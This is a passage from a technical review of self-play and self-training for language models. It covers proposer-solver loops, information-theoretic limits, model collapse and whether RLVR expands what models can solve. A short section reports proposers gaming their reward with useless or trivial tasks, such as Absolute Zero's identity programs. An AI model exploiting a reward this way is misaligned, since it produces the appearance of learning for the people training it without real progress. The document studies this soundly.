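The proposer tries to bring this probability to one half, which happens when τ equals φ. Suppose the solver's ability φ is 0 and the proposer's questions have a difficulty τ of 0.5. The solver succeeds 38% of the time, so the proposer makes the questions slightly easier, lowering τ to 0.4. Meanwhile the solver trains and φ rises to 1. It would now succeed 62% of the time at a difficulty of 0.5, but at 0.4 it succeeds 65% of the time, which is further from one half, because the proposer adjusted to the solver's earlier ability.

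Fan and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs whenever the questions are slightly too hard for the old solver and slightly too easy for the new one, or the other way round if the solver gets worse. The theorem is about the proposer's reward after one small step, so it doesn't show that the solver stops improving. A proposer that adjusts quickly could catch up in the next iteration.

Fan and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by rerunning R-Zero and testing every solver on the questions from every iteration, using answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions became harder at iteration 3, easier for all the solvers at iteration 4 and harder again at iteration 5. Solvers averaged about 44% on the questions meant for them, with no trend towards 50%.

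R-Diverse has the same moving target, yet its questions grew steadily harder. The solver from its first iteration scored 55% on questions from iteration 1 and 41% on those from iteration 5, graded against answers from GPT-4o. Each new set was also close to the right difficulty, since the solver it was written for scored between 47% and 51%. The coupling therefore doesn't always cause oscillation.

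Wrong pseudo-labels are another problem. R-Zero rewards the proposer for questions on which the solver's answers are split, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. Filtering out questions with little agreement helps only up to a point, because the solver learns little from questions it already answers consistently.

DARC addresses both the labels and the moving target. It first trains a proposer to write questions about supplied documents at a requested level of difficulty, measured against a fixed solver. It then freezes the proposer and trains a solver on the proposer's questions, from easy to hard. To produce the labels, a copy of the solver reads the relevant document and votes on the answer, while the copy in training sees only the question. When Fan and colleagues used ordinary majority votes instead, the mathematics average on Qwen3-4B-Base fell slightly, from 66.7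 to 65.0. Access to the document didn't always help. The 4-billion-parameter model tended to answer better without it when the document was longer than 5,000 tokens.

DARC raised the average score of three base models across mathematics and general reasoning by 10.9 points and beat R-Zero on each model. But it uses a large collection of outside text. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the next token of the same documents raised its mathematics average by 9.8 points, compared with 13.6 for DARC. On the 8-billion-parameter model the gains were 2.2 and 7.8 points, so the questions contributed more there. DARC trains the proposer and then the solver, once each. This avoids the instability of repeated self-play but does not show how to make repetition work.

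Finally, the proposer may find questions that earn a high reward but teach nothing. For example, a solver might answer "A man walks 3 miles north and then 4 miles east. How far has he gone?" with 7 half the time and 5 the other half. The question then earns R-Zero's full reward, although the disagreement comes from the wording, and whichever answer wins the vote becomes the label. Running code prevents this kind of error but does not ensure that a task is worth doing. Liu and colleagues note that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to produce trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

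Wang and colleagues cite two relevant studies from 2026. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, by Bailey and colleagues, attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a proposer that exploits its reward. *Survive or Collapse*, by Pu and colleagues, finds that the rule for admitting tasks to training affects stability more than reward design does. If that holds widely, developers may gain more from rejecting bad tasks than from refining the reward.

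These explanations overlap, and no experiment has fully separated them. The bare loop in Wang and colleagues' study declined even though they report checking its answers against true ones, which would mean that wrong labels are not the only cause. But this is weak evidence, because it is unclear how they got true answers to newly written questions.

### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues' ATRI system uses a single measure, called learnable information gain, to check whether a loop has run out of material. It measures how hard a new round's text is to predict for a small model that has just trained on the previous round.

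For this they use Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. At each round they take a fresh copy and fine-tune it once on the previous round's questions and answers. They then calculate its average negative log-probability per token on a text, which they treat as the text's cost. Predictable text has a low cost, and unfamiliar text has a high one. The gain for round t is

C_t = (average cost of round t's text) − (average cost of round t − 1's text)

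If the small model's loss per token is 1.20 on the previous round's text and 1.50 on the new text, the gain is 0.30. If its loss on the new text is 1.21, the gain is 0.01, and the round has added almost nothing the small model could not already predict.

If the small model matched the previous round's distribution exactly, the gain would have a simple interpretation:

C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1})

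Here p_t is the distribution of text in round t. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved since the previous round, and the entropy H measures how varied the text is. The gain can be negative if the text has become much less varied.

Wang and colleagues use the gain to divide self-play into three phases. Accuracy rises while the gain is positive, levels off as the gain approaches zero, and then falls as training continues with the gain near zero. In the bare loop, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. They date the decline from round 9, but accuracy had already fallen from 43.0% to 38.3% by round 8.

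ATRI stops training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Wang and colleagues applied this rule to six methods: those in the table above, STaR, and SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human answers to its own. The gain first dropped below the threshold one to four rounds before each method's peak. The rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15 and 47.2% for the best checkpoint of each run. Stopping when accuracy on labelled problems no longer improved gave 47.0%, so the rule is useful mainly where no labelled problems are available.

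ATRI also gives more weight to questions and answers that are unusual by the same measure. With both the stopping rule and the weighting, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 53.6 on mathematics, about one point above R-Diverse. It averaged 51.3 without the stopping rule and 52.5 without the weighting, so most of the benefit came from ending the run in time. When Wang and colleagues continued training with questions from outside datasets, the average rose by another 2.1 points.

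The name "learnable information gain" overstates what the measure captures, because unfamiliar text need not be useful or correct. The small model would predict a page of random digits poorly, so the page would count as new, yet the solver could learn nothing from it. The measure is useful for detecting failure because self-play usually fails by becoming repetitive, but it might not detect a loop that fails by producing increasingly strange nonsense.

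### Three proposed remedies

Liu and colleagues use a different definition of learnable information, which would exclude the random digits. They ask how much reusable structure a model of limited size and computing time can find in the data. Their starting point is the shortest total description of the data:

minimum over P of { |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] }

X is the data, P is a model within the permitted limits, and |P| is the length of the model's description. For the best such model, |P| measures how much structure it has learned, and the second term measures how much still appears random to it. Trivial data has little of either. Data that is far too hard for the model to learn has little learnable structure but much apparent randomness. Useful tasks lie between these extremes, and which tasks are useful changes as the model changes.

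The paper proposes three ways to keep a loop in that region:

1. Asymmetric co-evolution. Writing a problem or checking an answer is often easier than solving the problem, so a weaker proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. Developers should then transfer the solver's improvement back to the other two roles. One way is to have the stronger solver write solutions or code and derive new questions from them.
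2. Capacity growth. A model of fixed size can absorb only so much structure. Developers should add parameters, activate more of the existing ones or allow longer reasoning as the tasks become richer.
3. Proactive information seeking. The system should look for outside documents or other sources that address its current failures, and write new tasks around them. A fixed collection of documents would eventually run out in the same way as a fixed set of questions.

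Liu and colleagues argue for this combination but haven't built a system that tests it. Their experiments are small and diagnostic. They used the three kinds of code task from Absolute Zero and estimated learnable information from how much easier each token was to predict after training than when a model first saw it. Stronger proposers generally produced data with more learnable information. As the solver grew larger, the amount first rose and then fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to large models memorising the data. Induction tasks contained much more learnable information than deduction or abduction tasks.

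In a second experiment, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply over repeated rounds of self-play. This fits the diagnosis that ordinary rewards don't guarantee steadily richer tasks, but it doesn't show that the remedies would produce such tasks. Of the three, outside information has the most direct evidence, since both DARC and the extended version of ATRI improved with it.

### Self-play that keeps improving for longer

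R-Diverse is the clearest evidence that self-play can keep improving a model after three iterations. Its average mathematics score rose in each of five iterations on both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, while R-Zero's declined. On the smaller model, the score rose from 42.6 before training to 50.7 after three iterations and 52.6 after five.

The improvement was already slowing, from about 2.7 points per iteration over the first three iterations to about 1 point per iteration over the next two. The solver trained for only 15 steps per iteration, or 75 in the whole run. In the longer test by Wang and colleagues, R-Diverse peaked at round 8 and had lost more than 4 points by round 15, so a better measure of repetition seems to delay the decline but not prevent it. R-Diverse also depends on separate models to translate questions into code and compare them, so some of its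 guidance comes from outside the loop.

In another form of self-play, copies of a model compete at games with fixed rules instead of writing questions for each other. This practice can evidently improve reasoning outside games. In Li and colleagues' comparison, training Qwen3-4B-Base on competitive games with a method called SPIRAL raised its average mathematics score from 42.6 to 47.0, only 2 points below R-Zero.

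MARSHAL, which also trains language models through self-play in games, generalises better than training against a fixed expert. A likely reason is that an opponent that improves with the learner keeps presenting new situations at a suitable level, while a fixed opponent rewards whatever works against it. The result doesn't show that the gains continue with more training. The rules of the games also determine who has won, an outside check that a closed loop on mathematics lacks.

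The gains from training against stronger opponents rise and then fall as the difference in skill grows. If rewards come only from winning, the decline is probably partly because a learner that almost always loses has few wins to learn from, just as a solver gains little from questions it almost never gets right. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that a wider gap between proposer and solver exposes more structure until the tasks exceed what the solver can absorb and begin to look like noise.

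## Whether a closed loop can gain anything new

In a closed loop, the model in training produces all the problems, answers and judgements. It computes them from the weights (its parameters) that it already has, so it can't gain unknown facts, such as the result of a match that it never read about. But it can gain consequences that it could work out from what it knows, such as the sum of two long numbers, so it is wrong to argue that a closed loop can't gain anything.

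### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let X be something about the world, P a model's weights and Q the text it generates. If the text depends on X only through the weights, then

I(Q; X) ≤ I(P; X)

The text a model writes carries no more information about X than its weights do. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds however many answers the model writes.

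Wang and colleagues, whose learnable information gain tracks how much new text each round of self-play adds, extend the inequality to training and call the result "Generative Containment". In round t, a model with weights P_t generates data Q_t, and training on that data produces new weights P_{t+1}. They assume that generation and training use no signal about X except the weights, and that any random numbers involved are unrelated to X. Then

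I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t, Q_t; X) = I(P_t; X)

The equality holds because the generated data contain no information about X beyond what is in the weights. The same reasoning applies to every round and any training algorithm, so no number of rounds can raise the information about X above its starting level.

Self-training can still raise a model's accuracy. Suppose a model has stored answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, 800 of the stored answers are right, and nothing in the weights indicates which ones. If yes and no are equally likely, the weights hold about 0.28 of the one bit needed to settle each question. Suppose also that random sampling makes the model give its stored answer only 90% of the time. It is then right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and each answer carries about 0.17 bits. Self-training can teach it to give the stored answer every time, which raises its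 accuracy to 80%. The inequality permits this improvement, called sharpening, because each answer then carries no more than the 0.28 bits already in the weights. The model needs information from outside itself to get past 80%.

The near-zero gains that Song and colleagues found on trivia questions are consistent with this. But the inequality doesn't explain why self-play gets worse, because it allows the information to stay constant. It also doesn't apply to the bare loop in Wang and colleagues' self-play tests, which is open by their own definition because they report checking its answers against true ones.

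### Working out what follows from what is known

The argument fails for mathematics. Shannon information, the kind in the inequality, measures uncertainty about which of several possibilities is true. Given the rules of arithmetic, the sum of two 50-digit numbers has only one possible value, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. This holds whether a model gets every sum wrong or every sum right, so the inequality does not limit how much a model can improve at addition.

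*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could derive every consequence of the rules at once, but a real model has to spend computation on each one. The paper therefore defines information relative to a time limit, using the shortest-description formula that Liu and colleagues apply to self-play. It calls the learnable structure in that formula "epiplexity" and the remaining apparent randomness "time-bounded entropy".

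A pseudorandom generator illustrates the difference. It stretches a short key into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin flips. If the key has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the key determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with limited computing time, the entropy is close to a million bits, assuming secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe. But the epiplexity stays near zero, because the string contains no pattern the observer could learn.

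Other computations do produce patterns. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and its two neighbours' states. Finzi and colleagues ran three such rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, which produces periodic behaviour, the models learned all there was to learn almost immediately. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost identical and use the same amount of computation, so computation alone doesn't guarantee useful training data.

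A simulator supplied the correct last row every time in this experiment, so the result shows that computation can create something to learn, but not that a model can do the computation reliably by itself. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the learned structure will help with any particular task.

AlphaZero is an example of knowledge gained through computation. It started with the rules of a board game such as chess, but no records of human games, and reached superhuman play. The rules and the learning algorithm fit in a short program, so by classical information theory the trained network contains almost no new information. Yet producing the network took thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips, and it holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

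AlphaZero relied on search and on the rules of the game, and a language model writing its own mathematics problems usually lacks an equivalent of either. Before each move, AlphaZero searched through possible continuations, using its network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion, and training taught the network to suggest that move directly, which made the next search stronger. The rules determined which moves were legal and who had won, so wrong evaluations eventually led to lost games. In majority-vote training, by contrast, a wrong answer that wins the vote earns the full reward.

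### From short sums to long ones

A language model can also extend a skill by training on its own unchecked answers, if the problems get harder in small steps. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model (14 million parameters) to add numbers. They started with two million correctly answered sums of up to 16 digits. In each later round, a program generated 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, the model answered them, and the researchers trained it on those answers and all the earlier data. Eventually it added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

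This worked because a model trained on n-digit sums can often answer sums of n + 1 digits mostly correctly, and training on those answers prepares it for the next step. The original model almost certainly could not have produced the 100-digit answers in any practical number of attempts, so the loop did more than make the model more likely to give answers it already gave.

The 100-digit result is for sums written backwards, with the units digit first, so that 58 + 67 = 125 becomes 85 + 76 = 521. Each digit of the answer then depends only on two digits and a carry. In ordinary notation, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that began at the units digit, so the task is harder. The unfiltered loop started from sums of up to 10 digits and collapsed within a few rounds. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded any answer much shorter than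 the longest in its batch. With this filter, the model reached 75 digits after 60 rounds, and accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

Multiplication needed a stronger filter. The model first learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits with the intermediate steps written out, but seven rounds of training on its own unfiltered answers brought it to only 13.7% accuracy on 6-by-6-digit problems. Lee and colleagues then trained five copies from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed. On 5-by-6-digit problems, the copies averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. Voting and the length filter together extended near-perfect accuracy to 9-by-9-digit problems. Separately trained copies tend to make different mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence that an answer is right than agreement among samples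 from one model.

When too many wrong answers get through, they cause what Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". Mistakes on n-digit problems make the model worse at n + 1 digits, so the next round's data contain more mistakes. When the researchers added errors on purpose, the model tolerated them up to a threshold and then failed. It tolerated more after 20 rounds than after 5. The model rarely corrected its old mistakes, and on 19-digit sums it had originally answered wrongly, its accuracy fell further as training went on.

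The loop used no new answer keys, but it had a good deal of outside structure. Researchers supplied correct starting examples and kept them in the training data throughout. A program wrote the problems, and the number of digits gave an exact measure of difficulty. The procedure for addition is also the same at every length, so the starting examples already determine the right answers to longer sums. Few subjects offer all of this. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty for mathematics in general, and that multiplication without the intermediate steps extends poorly to longer numbers. They also tried a faster schedule for addition, which added several lengths per round, but they chose the lengths by testing the model against true answers, which a closed loop would not have.

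### Model collapse

A closed loop can also lose what it started with. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models trained on the output of earlier models produce less and less varied text, and eventually text unlike the original data. Researchers call this model collapse.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to show how a closed loop can lose information. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times, get no 2, and make a new die whose probabilities match those rolls. The new die can never land on 2. Ten rolls of a fair die have a 16% chance of containing no 2 and a 73% chance of missing at least one face. If you make each new die from ten rolls of the previous one, lost faces never return, and eventually only one is left. Language models also introduce error because they never fit their training data exactly.

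Rare items disappear first. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analyse a model that only learns how often each word occurs, with each generation trained on a sample from the last. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, the probability that it survives k generations is at least

1 − e^(−λ/k)

A word that occurs five times is guaranteed only a 39% chance of surviving ten generations, while one that occurs a thousand times is guaranteed a chance above 99.99% of surviving a hundred. Suresh and colleagues conclude that common words and phrases may take a great many generations to disappear.

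In this simple model, each word's share drifts at random, and its expected value never changes. Wang and colleagues, however, sampled answers from a real language model at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens entirely. They point out that training on such samples moves probability towards answers the model already favours. A closed loop that samples this way would therefore lose rare answers faster than through random drift alone.

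The standard example of collapse assumes that each generation learns only from the one before and that nobody checks the data. Changing either condition can prevent collapse. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a simple remedy, which is to keep some human-written data and add generated data to it. In the die example, suppose the original data are 60 rolls with ten of each face, and every later training set combines those 60 with 60 new ones. The share of 2s can then never fall below 10/120, or about 8%, so 2s can always come back. Keeping the original data protects what the model learned from it, but doesn't by itself make the model better.

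### How much correct data is enough

Filtering can do more than prevent collapse. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, ask how much outside help a model needs to keep improving until it answers every question in a fixed set correctly. Each round of their procedure has four steps:

1. The model gives k answers to each question, and a checker looks for a correct one.
2. Correct answers go into the training data.
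3. Questions without a correct answer go to an outside "weak labeller", which must answer at least a fraction β of them correctly. It doesn't have to indicate which of its answers are right.
4. The weak labeller's answers also go into the training data, with a total weight α, and the model trains on everything collected so far.

The idea comes from boosting, a method for building an accurate classifier out of many weak ones. A boosting algorithm trains a classifier that is slightly better than guessing, gives more weight to the examples that classifier got wrong, trains another on the reweighted examples, and combines their votes. Amin and colleagues also concentrate on the hardest remaining examples, but where boosting assumes good data and a weak learner, they assume that the learner is strong enough to fit its training data perfectly and that most of the outside data may be wrong.

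They prove that the final model answers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the questions correctly, with high probability, if α and β are both above zero and the number of rounds T and of answers k satisfy

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

k ≥ (2 log T + log |P|)/β

where |P| is the number of questions. Suppose the weak labeller is right only 10% of the time, the target is 95% accuracy, α is 0.05 and there are 7,000 questions. Then 58 rounds with 170 answers per question are enough. The main reason is that the labeller solves at least a tenth of the remaining questions in each round, so the unsolved set shrinks exponentially. Once a question has a correct answer in the training data, the model has a reasonable chance of repeating it, and the checker then adds more correct copies.

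The theorem needs very little correct outside data, but it does need a checker that never misjudges the model's answers. The labeller must also reach the fraction β on whatever questions remain, including the hardest. Amin and colleagues admit that human labellers who have solved the easiest questions will do much worse on the rest, but argue that people could work from the improving model's nearly correct attempts, which would keep β from falling towards zero. The proof covers only the questions in the training set.

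The experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and 7,000 problems from GSM8K. After five rounds, the method was compared with training on unfiltered answers and with training only on correct ones.

| Training | Test accuracy | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 21.0% | 62.6% |
| Unfiltered answers | 15.3% | 13.9% | 39.3% |
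| Correct answers only | 37.1% | 49.7% | 72.8% |
| Boosting, random questions to labeller | 42.0% | 54.2% | 78.3% |
| Boosting, failed questions to labeller | 44.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Unfiltered training reduced accuracy and coverage, as the theory of model collapse predicts. Filtering alone roughly matched one round of fine-tuning on human-written solutions, which gave a test accuracy of 36.9%. Boosting did better, even though it added some wrong answers to the training data.

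The outside help came mostly from the true answers. The weak labeller was the original Gemma model with 56,000 extra attempts per round, shared among the questions it received. In the first round the model would fail on roughly 2,600 questions, so each would get about 21 more attempts. The researchers used the true answers to select correct attempts, and added a wrong one only where every attempt had failed. With these extra attempts, boosting used about twice as many samples as filtering alone, which may explain part of its advantage. Sending the labeller failed questions instead of random ones added 2.6 points to test accuracy.

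The advantage was less clear on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with only 374 training examples. With boosting, the model solved 84.0% of the training problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 69.0% with filtering alone. But on the test problems, boosting scored 32.8%, filtering alone scored 32.0%, and the version that sent random questions to the labeller scored 33.4%.

Experiments can serve as the answer key in AI-assisted AI research. If a model proposes a change to a training method and researchers try it, the result depends on data, code and measurements outside the model's weights. That result can show that the proposal was wrong, which more text from the same model could not do reliably. The research is therefore an open loop, and the data-processing inequality doesn't limit what the loop can gain. Progress still depends on how quickly researchers can run experiments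 and whether the tests measure the right thing. If the model also judges the results without an independent check, its errors can re-enter the loop.

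## Reinforcement learning with an outside check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, can greatly raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether it also raises coverage, the share of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. If it doesn't, RLVR only makes a model more reliable on problems its base model could already solve with enough attempts.

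### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They also included two models with high scores on the AIME competition. They drew 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two small competition sets. They gave each base model the same prompt as its trained version.

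The trained models scored higher when allowed only a few attempts per question, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The same reversal occurred on programming and image questions.

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had missed. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a run of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

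Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and measured both quantities throughout training.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
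| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in test accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, test accuracy rose by 3.2 points and coverage fell by 4.4.

The evidence that coverage fails to grow is stronger than the evidence that it always shrinks. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three left coverage on the test problems at 69.2% to 69.7%, about the same as the base model's. The GRPO figures in that comparison match the 150-step checkpoint, so Yue and colleagues probably measured all six algorithms before most of the decline in coverage. They also argue that the trained model's solutions already lie within the base model's distribution, because the base model assigns those solutions high probability, but they tested this on 16 solutions to each of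 only two problems.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) allowed many more attempts per problem, with 4,096 or 8,192 in mathematics for most models and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
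| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Luck accounts for some of these changes. If two identical models each solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 23% chance that only the first will solve it in a test of 8,192 attempts, and the same chance that only the second will. But luck produces gains and losses equally often, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains. It could explain the small difference for the Phi-4 model.

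The larger models could still do nearly everything they could do before, and it was mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter models that lost abilities. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

### Why the hardest problems teach nothing

Under GRPO, a problem on which every rollout fails contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains a right answer is

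1 − (1 − 0.0001)^16 ≈ 0.0016

or about 0.16%, which is one group in 625. If training passes over the problem ten times, the chance of ever seeing a right answer is still only 1.6%.

A coverage test gives the same model many more attempts. With 1,024 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. Out of a hundred such problems, the test would count about ten as solved by the base model, while a training run of ten passes would find a right answer to one or two. RLVR therefore can't learn directly from many of the problems counted in a base model's coverage at large k.

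This explains why coverage doesn't grow. The losses have more to do with entropy collapse, in which a model's answers become less varied as training goes on. The entropy of a set of choices with probabilities p_i is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose a model uses four approaches to a type of problem equally often, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. One approach works on most of the training problems, and training favours it until the model uses it 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The entropy falls to 0.24 bits. On a problem that only one of the other three approaches can solve, the chance of success in one attempt falls from 25% to 1%, and coverage in 16 attempts falls from 99% to 15%.

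The process is self-reinforcing. Every correct rollout in a group has the same advantage, so if two approaches both work and one appears ten times as often, training reinforces the more common one ten times as often. As the model's answers converge, more groups contain only rollouts with the same reward, and those groups stop contributing to training.

Yue and colleagues tried to restore the variety after training by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 during training also helped slightly, though they had enough compute for only 220 steps of that run. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made coverage at 128 attempts much worse.

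Temperature is a poor remedy, perhaps partly because varied wording does not guarantee varied answers. Wu and colleagues found that some models became less certain about each token on average after training, while their final answers became less varied.

Other kinds of training on the same material don't have this drawback. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning with DAPO. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning version scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% against 36.0%), but the fine-tuned version scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.1%). Reinforcement learning reduced total coverage on four of the six benchmarks, and fine-tuning reduced it on none.

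### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts an attempt as correct if its final answer is right, however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that much of base models' lead at large k comes from right answers reached through wrong or incomplete reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judges the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

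They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model overtakes the trained one on AIME 2024. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every budget up to 1,024 attempts.

Wen and colleagues also prove that a reward for final answers can improve reasoning that no program reads. Let c be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. If α is greater than β, and the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers, the average advantages are

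- for sound reasoning, (1 − c)(α − β)/σ
- for unsound reasoning, −c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a fifth of the rollouts are sound, sound ones are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. Then σ is 0.44, a sound rollout has an average advantage of +1.46, and an unsound one has −0.36. Training makes sound reasoning more common.

The theorem is compatible with the view it was meant to refute. It excludes groups in which every rollout fails, and it concerns how often a model reasons soundly, which is a kind of single-attempt accuracy. A model could therefore behave exactly as the theorem predicts without ever solving a new problem.

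Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning also can't explain every crossing. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME 2024 problems whose answers the 7-billion-parameter base model could sometimes guess without working through them. On the remaining 18, the pass@k curves followed much the same pattern. The researchers then read the correct answers to the problems the models rarely solved, and found sound reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The crossing also appears in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

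The judge may favour trained models too. It requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so it could reject a sound solution that skips steps, and base models probably write more solutions like that. CoT-Pass@K still weakens the claim that large base models really solve more AIME problems than their trained versions.

### Longer training on varied tasks

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, who developed the ProRL training method in 2025, suggested that earlier RLVR runs had stopped too early and covered too few subjects for models to discover anything. ProRL starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and trains it for a long time on a wide range of tasks. It adds several measures against entropy collapse to GRPO:

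- Separate limits on increases and decreases in probability. Under a common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% gains nothing from rising above 1.2% in one update, so rare choices grow slowly. A looser upper limit lets them grow faster.
- Dynamic sampling, which replaces groups that are all right or all wrong.
- A drift penalty whose reference copy is periodically replaced by the current model, so that the penalty doesn't tie a long run to its starting point.

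The counts by Wu and colleagues are a fair test of this method, since four of the paper's eight authors also worked on ProRL and the puzzles included ones that the ProRL paper had described as hard for the starting model. Wu and colleagues found real expansion on three types of puzzle, including one that involves colouring a network of 20 points. On these, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tried. On another set of colouring puzzles, its single-attempt accuracy was 96%, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

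Outside mathematics, version 2 gained 39 problems, which made up 3.6% of its successes, and lost 113. Within mathematics, it gained 9, or 0.7% of its successes, and lost 62. Compared with version 1, it gained 12 more problems and lost 12 more. A separate analysis of checkpoints within a training run found that coverage on Minerva and AIME 2025 rose for a while and then ended below where it began. Long, varied training can therefore add abilities, but the measures against entropy collapse have not stopped it from removing others.

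### Composing known skills

A model may know two operations but be unable to apply one after the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach this ability. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names, so that pretraining couldn't have taught a model what they do. For example, if func_15 reverses a string and func_16 repeats it, then func_16(func_15(ab)) is baba.

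First they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. They showed it the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed. They then divided the functions into two sets, trained the model further on one set with only the names visible, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
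|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number, provided the model had already learned the game's basic operations.

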